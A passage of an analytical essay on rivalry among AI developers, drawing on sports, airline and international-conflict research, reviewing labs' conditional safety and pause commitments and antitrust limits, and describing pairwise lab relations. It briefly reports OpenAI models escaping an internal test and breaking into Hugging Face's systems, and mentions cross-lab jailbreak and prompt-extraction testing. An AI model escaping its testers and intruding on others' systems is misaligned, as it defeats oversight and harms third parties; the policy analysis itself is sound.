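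The study tests an idea of the sociologist Roger Gould, who argued that people come into conflict when it is unclear which of them ranks higher. Each then expects the other to give way. Piezunka and colleagues measured this ambiguity by comparing the two drivers' results against everyone else. For each driver they counted how often that season he or she had finished ahead of every other driver, and how often behind. If one driver has beaten three others 3, 2 and 1 times and another has beaten them 3, 1 and 1 times, their records are almost the same. With *d* as the total distance between two drivers' records, their similarity is

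1 − *d*/(the largest distance between any two drivers at that point in the season).

The score is 0 for the least similar pair and would be 1 for two identical records.

Without any controls, the odds of at least one collision were more than ten times as high for pairs at the top of this scale as for pairs at the bottom. But similar drivers also tend to be near each other on the track, where they have more chance to collide, so Piezunka and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two drivers' starting positions. Similarity still predicted collisions after this and other controls, which included the track, the year, how often each driver had collided in the past, and the gaps in championship points, age and experience.

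They then compared each pair only with itself at other times, so a driver's aggressive temperament or a permanent feud can't explain the differences between races. A pair was still more likely to collide when its records had become more alike. Conflict within a pair can therefore change with how similar the drivers' records are, even while their characters stay the same. The weak point is the measure of exposure to collisions, because starting positions do not show which drivers were next to each other forty laps later.

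The effect was statistically significant among drivers close in age, among those with more points, and late in the season once the order had settled, but not in the opposite conditions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the effect depends on these conditions, since an effect can be significant in one half of the data and not in the other even when it is nearly the same size in both.

The link between similarity and collisions also appeared only in good weather. Piezunka and colleagues suggest that in dangerous conditions, drivers put survival first and would lose more respect by endangering a colleague. If so, a shared danger can suppress hostility between particular rivals, and it might do the same among AI developers, provided they recognised it in time.

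Competitors in these sports have less reason for restraint than AI developers do, because a collision ends the race for only a driver or two and a basketball game does not endanger the league. Developers that fear a catastrophe have a reason to hold back whichever rival they face. Pair effects could therefore explain less of developers' conduct than of sports teams' feelings, even if the companies' leaders disliked each other just as much.

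### Companies that meet in many markets

Frequent contact can also make companies compete less aggressively with one another, which economists call mutual forbearance. A company that attacks a competitor in one market has to expect retaliation in all the others where the two meet. Kilduff and colleagues think that companies in such cases still feel the rivalry but don't act on it because they fear retaliation.

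Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when meeting the same rival in several markets helps companies keep prices high. In an example using numbers from Thomas (1998), *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, two companies sell the same product. While both keep the price high, each earns half the monopoly profit in every period. A company that undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, and after that neither earns anything. Let δ be the present value of one unit of profit in the next period. With a monopoly profit of 1, cooperation is worth ½/(1 − δ) to each company and undercutting is worth 1, so cooperation lasts if δ is at least 0.5.

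Now suppose the companies also meet in a market where the future counts for less, so that δ² takes the place of δ. On its own, this market needs δ² to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, it is enough for the two conditions to hold in total:

δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.618.

Two companies with a δ of 0.65 could then cooperate in both markets, but without the link they could cooperate only in the first. The first market has more deterrence than it needs, and the link makes the surplus available in the second. Linking two identical markets doesn't help companies cooperate in this model, because neither market has a surplus that the other lacks. The number of markets two companies share is therefore at best a rough guide to how much they can restrain themselves.

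Linking markets can also spread conflict from one market to another. Thomas considers companies that cannot tell whether poor sales come from weak demand or from a rival's secret price cut. Each of two markets has a one in four chance of weak demand, which the companies punish as if it were cheating. The probability that cooperation breaks down in both markets is 1/16 if the companies treat them separately, but 7/16 if weak demand in either one ends cooperation in both. Thomas notes that real companies could use subtler strategies, but the risk applies to AI developers too. Two companies with many dealings have more to threaten each other with, and a misunderstanding about one dealing can damage the rest.

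Much of the evidence comes from airlines. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied the 1,000 largest American routes and found higher fares where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. People in the industry described a "golden rule" of not starting price wars on routes that mattered to a competitor, for fear of how it would respond. An increase in this contact from the 25th percentile of routes to the 75th raised fares by about 5%.

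Ciliberto and Williams (2012), in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, repeated this analysis with fares from 2006 to 2008 and found an increase of 3 to 4%. Because large airlines might prefer routes where fares are high anyway, Ciliberto and Williams also used data on airport gates. Airlines lease gates for many years, so the leases influence where they fly but hardly respond to current fares. With these data, the estimated increase rose to between 6.5 and 8.5%.

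Their full model estimates how much each pair of airlines cooperates. In the second quarter of 2007, Delta and Alaska served 35 of the same markets and did not cooperate on fares, while Delta and US Air served 1,150 of the same markets and cooperated almost perfectly. Sharing more markets increased cooperation only for pairs that shared few or a moderate number. But the model calculates cooperation from the number of shared markets, so it gives the same result for any two pairs with the same number. It could not detect two airlines that cooperated unusually little for the number of markets they shared.

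Other researchers dispute how far forbearance extends, or whether it explains the pattern at all. *Measuring Strategic Firm Interaction in Product-Quality Choices* finds no sign of forbearance in how often airlines fly. *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) shows that changes in contact can alter the quantity a company supplies in a market by up to 50% without collusion.

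Two companies may also compete harder as they come to share a few markets, then less as they share many. Baum and Korn (1999), in *Dynamics of dyadic competitive interaction*, tracked how pairs of Californian commuter airlines entered and left each other's markets. Their results help explain why an airline fights some competitors harder than others. They also found that the relationships were often lopsided. Among European airlines between 2001 and 2006, this kind of rivalry first increased and then decreased as two airlines met in more territories.

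Passengers pay more when airlines compete less, but AI developers that hold back for the sake of safety may protect the public, including people who never use their products. The same threats of retaliation could support either kind of restraint. Two developers that compete in chatbots, coding tools and cloud computing have more ways to punish a broken safety promise than two that meet in a single market, but they also have more ways to keep prices high together. If airlines can avoid price wars while still competing on the number of flights, developers might cooperate on some matters, such as sharing accident reports, while racing on others.

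### Speed and quality in science

Unlike the airline studies, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, measures whether competitors cut corners to be first. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attracted the most competition, took the least time and produced the lowest-quality structures.

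The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This points to a sender effect, since an employer's rewards affect how its staff respond to the same race. The main result resembles common pressure, because a valuable prize made everyone who pursued it hurry. Hill and Stein compared projects, not pairs of laboratories, so they cannot show whether scientists rushed more when a particular rival was working on the same protein. But this is the closest of these cases to the trade-off between speed and safety, and it shows that a race can lower quality without any personal rivalry.

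### Are democracies peaceful in general, or only toward each other?

Political scientists have long debated a similar question about states. Democracies have rarely gone to war with one another. One explanation is a sender effect, in which democracies are peaceful in general, perhaps because voters suffer in wars. Another is a pair effect, in which democracies fight dictatorships as readily as other states do but are peaceful toward other democracies, perhaps because they trust each other's institutions.

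These invented figures show how often, per 1,000 cases, one state would attack another in a year under each explanation:

| Attacker | Target | Democracies are peaceful in general | Democracies are peaceful only toward each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | 2 | 2 |
| Democracy | Dictatorship | 2 | 6 |
| Dictatorship | Democracy | 6 | 6 |
| Dictatorship | Dictatorship | 6 | 6 |

Democracies might rarely fight each other because they are less likely to attack any country, or because they are less likely to attack other democracies in particular. Under either explanation, a researcher who compared pairs of democracies with all other pairs would find less conflict between democracies. The explanations differ only in how democracies treat dictatorships, so the data have to include mixed pairs and record who attacked whom.

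Peace between democracies would differ from most pair effects in basketball because it would come from the combination of the two states' types of government and would not require any history between them. AI developers could also have pair effects of this kind. For example, companies that let outsiders test their models might trust only one another, even if they had never dealt with each other.

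Research on democracies and dictatorships also shows why it matters which side started a dispute. Earlier studies had found that democracies and personalist dictatorships, in which one leader holds nearly all the power, were especially likely to clash, and had blamed the democracies. In 2003 Dan Reiter and Allan Stam tested this with almost a million observations of how one state acted toward another between 1945 and 1995. They found that personalist dictators were more likely to start disputes with democracies, but found no clear evidence that democracies were more likely to start disputes with personalist dictators.

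Reiter and Stam's method assumed that observations were independent of each other after controlling for the states' measured characteristics. That is unlikely, because one aggressive state appears in nearly 200 pairs. Dorff and Ward (2013), in *Networks, Dyads, and the Social Relations Model*, argue that looking at one pair at a time is incomplete for this reason, and propose the social relations model as a remedy. Minhas, Dorff and colleagues (2021), in *Taking dyads seriously*, use an extended version that adds sender effects, receiver effects and reciprocity to an ordinary regression, and allows for groups of states that tend to have the same enemies.

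They first tried it on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. The ordinary method often missed the true effect, while the extended one performed about as well as a regression that had all the relevant information. They then re-analysed three well-known studies of conflict:

| Study | Original finding | Result of the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter and Stam (2003) | Personalist dictatorships attack democracies, but not the reverse | Confirmed |
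| Weeks (2012) | Dictatorships run by the military or by a single strong leader start more conflicts than those run by a civilian party | Not confirmed |
| Gibler (2017) | Conflict depends on when states entered the international system, not on whether they are equally powerful | Partly confirmed |

Jessica Weeks's result is a reason to be cautious about explaining conduct by the character of the actor. She made a claim about which kinds of dictatorship are aggressive in general, which is a sender effect. Once the analysis allowed for the connections between pairs, the estimates became too imprecise to support any conclusion. She may still be right, but a handful of very active states can make a whole category look aggressive. A similar claim about AI, such as that companies with outside investors race harder, would depend on far fewer cases.

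Individual states still differed after Minhas and colleagues accounted for type of government, alliances and military strength. Iraq, Iran and Israel started or continued more conflicts than the model predicted, and Sweden and Finland fewer. Israel and Sweden are both democracies, so type of government does not explain the difference between them.

None of the three re-analyses settles whether democracies are peaceful in general. Reiter and Stam's estimate of how often democracies attack personalist dictatorships was too uncertain to show a tendency in either direction, so it is not evidence of restraint. The confirmed result is still useful because it identifies which type of state is aggressive toward which other type. A single hostility score for each pair of states would have missed which side was responsible.

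States resemble AI developers more than sports teams do, since a war can ruin both sides and many people who aren't fighting. But unlike an attack, a developer's overall speed isn't aimed at a particular rival. Researchers can observe nearly 200 states over half a century, but there are only a few frontier developers and their history is short, which limits how the method could be applied to them.

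Some conflicts between two states also stem from their relations with a third. Minhas and colleagues point to Poland, which took part in the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nothing in the relations between Poland and Iraq explains this, but Poland often joined coalitions led by the United States. Similarly, two AI developers might be at odds because each depends on a different government or investor. Someone who studied only those two companies could easily mistake this for a quarrel that began between them.

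## What developers have promised, and which rivals the promises depend on

AI developers have published promises about when they will hold back, and many of these promises depend on what other companies do. The conditions show whether a developer says it is watching one particular competitor, competitors of a certain kind, or the whole field.

### Safe rivals and careless ones

The most generous promise is in the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. OpenAI feared that the final stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

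The promise depends on a rival's character, which OpenAI would judge itself. If OpenAI distrusted one company's leaders, it could decide that they were not value-aligned. A condition written about a kind of rival could then, in practice, exclude that particular company.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it tests models for dangerous abilities and chooses safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

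Any one careless company can trigger this clause, so it describes a receiver effect. If several developers had the same clause and used it fully, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The check on overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI carries out that check itself. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was on its way. In the breach, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework in use.

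In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework from the same month refers to rivals only indirectly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the danger, so the promise would not cover a model whose dangerous abilities were already available elsewhere.

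Such clauses are based on the assumption that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help from a less careful company. That is more convincing for terrorism, where an attacker needs only one unguarded model, than for AI systems escaping their developers' control, where every additional unguarded system brings a separate chance of disaster.

### Anthropic's promises about its lead

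Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. But Anthropic could lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

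In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from recommendations for the industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it concedes that this has not happened yet. Two of the company's explanations for the change concern pressure on the field as a whole. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, in an interview that PC Gamer quoted, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Quartz mentions the other explanation, that the political climate had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

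An appendix on competitors contains three promises. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm waits until either safety or its rival catches up.

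The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make an equally strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. The third promise applies if even one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

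None of the three requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, since Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. This situation is also what worries people most about a race, and it may be common. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A single careless company near the front can therefore mean that neither promise to delay applies, much as the most hostile rival determines the leader's level of safety in the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

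Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its rivals' safety, so uncertainty also frees it to proceed. It often cannot see rivals' unreleased models. But the company says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

### Offers to slow down together

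On 4 June 2026 Anthropic went further, writing that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify this. The post, described in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, was about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design their own successors with little human help. In the sentence, which Felstead (2026) quotes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic predicts what it would do but does not commit to doing it.

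To meet the conditions for a pause, several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

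Some critics thought the offer was safe to make because nobody would accept it. Gary Marcus, a researcher at New York University, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. He connected the post with the company's coming share listing, for which Anthropic had filed a confidential prospectus that same week, Quartz reported. The listing gives the company a motive to look responsible, but that doesn't show it would refuse a pause if its conditions were met.

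In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps with different conditions:

1. Outside evaluators, such as METR, get lasting access to each frontier company, similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This requires the other companies and, for some kinds of coordination, help from governments.
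3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

The unconditional step makes a company easier to check, while the two steps that would limit its speed depend on others. Because a company can make itself easier to check without falling behind, doing so is weaker evidence of restraint than slowing down would be. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also doubts that evaluators will have much power. Amodei compares them to the officials regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to those officials because the government can impose serious penalties.

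Amodei's position on pausing is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June post. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked for pacing instead, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

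OpenAI also prefers joint action to acting alone. After the Hugging Face breach, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among frontier developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. A later OpenAI post proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and OpenAI head Sam Altman have both said in the past that they would stop if the others did.

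OpenAI has also set itself some conditions that do not mention rivals. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it has pledged to pause development when a model reaches the "critical" level of danger, until it has better controls. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It described the steps as initial guidelines and was still working on a formal framework.

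### The promises sorted by condition

| Depends on | Date | Developer | Promise or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready (replaced in February 2026) |
| No rival | April 2025 | OpenAI | Pause development at the critical level until controls improve |
| No rival | September 2026 | Anthropic | Give outside evaluators lasting access |
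| No rival | September 2026 | OpenAI | Document safety before continuing a frontier training run |
| No rival | November 2026 | Anthropic | Stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely |
| One named rival | | | No example |
| A kind of rival | April 2018 | OpenAI | Assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI |
| A kind of rival | February 2025 | Meta | Stop work on a uniquely dangerous model, which excludes dangers already available elsewhere |
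| A kind of rival | April 2025 | OpenAI | Possibly weaken safeguards if a frontier developer releases a high-risk system without them |
| A kind of rival | February 2026 | Anthropic | Try to match any competitor's better safeguard |
| Every frontier developer | February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adopt some safeguards, perhaps only if others do |
| Every frontier developer | February 2026 | Anthropic | Match competitors' precautions, with delays if necessary, if all of them are safe |
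| Every frontier developer | June 2026 | Anthropic | Slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do |
| Every frontier developer | September 2026 | Anthropic | Limit the pace together with companies in democracies, then with other countries |
| Every frontier developer | Late 2026 | OpenAI | Meet shared safety thresholds before going further |
| A lead over the rest | February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay a highly capable model while clearly ahead |

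Most of the conditions refer to all rivals or a class of them, and none names a company. Taken literally, they suggest that a developer's restraint depends on how careless its competitors are and on pressure from the whole field, not on its relations with any one competitor. This distinction is less clear in a small field. If only three companies are at the frontier, a promise that depends on "other developers" depends on what two companies do.

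Conditions like these are weak evidence of how a developer will behave. Each developer usually decides for itself whether its condition holds, and faces no fixed penalty for breaking its promise, which it can also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, although the last four made mostly small changes. Mengesha warns of "cheap talk", meaning announcements that cost nothing and nobody expects the speaker to honour, and suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The conditions can also make a company look less willing to hold back than it is. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed some of their training although their rivals had not agreed to do the same.

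### What the employees signed

On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the number had reached 1,324 in the version that Willison described. The first 20 names, which are mostly those of senior people, come from these organisations:

| Organisation | Among the first 20 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
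| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

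These counts are weak evidence of support within each company, because prominent people come first on the list. Amodei is the only head of a frontier company among the 20, and none of the 20 works for xAI or a Chinese developer.

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI progress, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were worried about where the technology was going. Schulman wrote in a personal comment that companies should start designing ways to slow progress without waiting for the government.

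This is the clearest statement from inside the industry that developers face a common pressure. But employees of competing companies could hardly have agreed to blame one of them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there were "many bitter rivalries and disagreements in the industry". The statement therefore shows what people in rival companies could agree on in public, and some rivalries may still matter more than others.

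### Whether a lone pause only hands over the lead

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would change which company leads but would not create a way for society to decide what should happen next. Less careful developers might catch up, and the company that paused would lose some of its ability to study and influence the most advanced systems. Felstead points to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. This is evidence that outside appeals achieve little, but it does not show how rivals would respond if one developer stopped.

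Critics of the June post think other developers might follow if Anthropic paused first. In their scenario, Anthropic stops work on new capabilities for three months, lets outsiders verify this, and asks the others to join. Hassabis and Altman would then have to act on their earlier remarks or explain why not, and the news could persuade governments that the danger was real. A partial precedent for the effect on governments came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency responded to the model by calling for a German AI safety institute, though she may have been reacting more to the model's abilities than to Anthropic's caution.

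The critics expect OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow more readily than Meta, xAI or Chinese companies, so even they think the result depends on who the rivals are. Others reply that a company can make this gesture only once and that it would probably fail. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead wants a pause to signal to China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

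A lone pause can still achieve something, since a single restrained lab lowers the risk in Gan's main scenario. Amodei also believes one company's example can change others. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

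A recent example is the use of outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations. The White House Accord had recommended similar steps in the meantime, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government as well as, or instead of, Anthropic. A developer also gives up much less by copying this practice than by matching a pause.

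### How antitrust law limits agreements

US antitrust law might prevent even developers that trust each other from agreeing to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a joint pause could be illegal *per se*, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

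The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a single contract, the risk is high. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and starts the pauses. That is easier to defend than a single contract, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

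A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, but the same steps help a court establish that they made an illegal agreement.

Developers that agree to pause may be liable under antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the potential victims are neither buyers nor sellers of AI. But companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal authorities chose not to.

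Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees two ways to make a pause lawful. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. This guidance would reduce uncertainty but would not bind the states. The more reliable solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined levels of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead also considers milder forms of cooperation, such as joint safety testing and sharing information.

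He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it to hide ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would also spare the leading companies some of the cost of competing with each other.

Antitrust law may also help explain why developers name no rival in their published promises. If a company offered to slow down provided a named competitor did too, it would come closer to proposing an agreement than if it said how it would respond to the whole field. Its lawyers would probably prefer the broader wording, even if its executives had a particular competitor in mind.

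## How American developers deal with one another, pair by pair

Contracts and lawsuits between developers can show whether a developer treats some competitors differently from others, because they involve specific companies, while developers' published promises name no rival. These dealings are weaker evidence about speed, because two companies can trade with or sue each other without changing how fast either trains its next model.

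The widest record of these ties comes from Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for news about 36 model developers in each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model pick out the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. Two of the most persistent ties join a developer to a cloud-computing company that also builds its own models:

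| Pair | Months with any tie (of 48) | Investment | Supply | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 48 | 48 | 39 | 47 |
| Google and Anthropic | 44 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

The table counts a month with a small deal the same as a month with a huge one, so it shows how steady a pair's ties are but not the size of their deals.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. OpenAI's founders started OpenAI in 2015, partly to keep Google from building AGI alone. The evidence is emails that became exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could use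 AGI to create a dictatorship.

Another objection in the 2017 email was to giving Musk control of OpenAI, since he could then become a dictator himself. The founders were therefore afraid of any one person controlling AGI, and in 2015 Google was the company most likely to build it. The founders named Google as a rival in the emails, but the emails don't show whether they distrusted Google in particular or would have distrusted any company in the lead.

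The two companies have since done some business. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent computing power from Google Cloud, and Cen and colleagues' data record OpenAI distributing its models there. Each has also treated a launch by the other as an emergency. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Altman declared one in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Both companies were reacting to a specific rival, but their concern was product quality, and these episodes are not evidence that either cut its safety work.

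On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Neither Anthropic nor Google immediately commented, and Lehane did not say what the work had produced.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

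Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who founded Anthropic. He explained the break in early 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the group had concluded that models would keep improving as developers used more data and computing power. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed, but the group did not think those leaders took the resulting need for care seriously. This is one side's account, and Amodei declined to give his reasons in detail.

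In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless tested the safety of each other's released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to trick the model into revealing a secret phrase from its instructions. The Claude models did as well as OpenAI's o3, or slightly better. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's tests had found room for improvement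 in OpenAI's models, including in how readily they helped with misuse.

OpenAI was thus willing to publish results in which a rival beat it. But the exchange covered only models already on the market, so the results could be used to improve later models but not to delay or prevent the release of the ones tested. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

The exchange overlapped with a commercial dispute. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. A single score for how well two developers get along would be misleading, since this pair was hostile in business and cooperative on safety in the same month.

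OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would again have excluded unreleased models, which are the most important ones to test if the results are to delay a release.

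*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports second-hand that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests possible obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. These are guesses about this deal, but the last points to a real dilemma, because the threat of liability would make a developer more likely to heed a rival's warning but also reluctant to ask for one.

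OpenAI and Anthropic also respond to each other's safety announcements. On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay a training run, OpenAI published two proposed safety principles for the whole industry, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). OpenAI had already published a new safety framework on 18 November, so it was not simply reacting to Anthropic. Rivalry can produce some caution as well as haste if developers compete for a reputation for safety and somebody checks whether they do what they announce.

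### Google and Anthropic

Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier, customer, distributor and competitor. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Google owned a 13.4% stake, worth about $147 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing and added about $10 billion alongside it. Google's shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to make Anthropic slow down or speed up.

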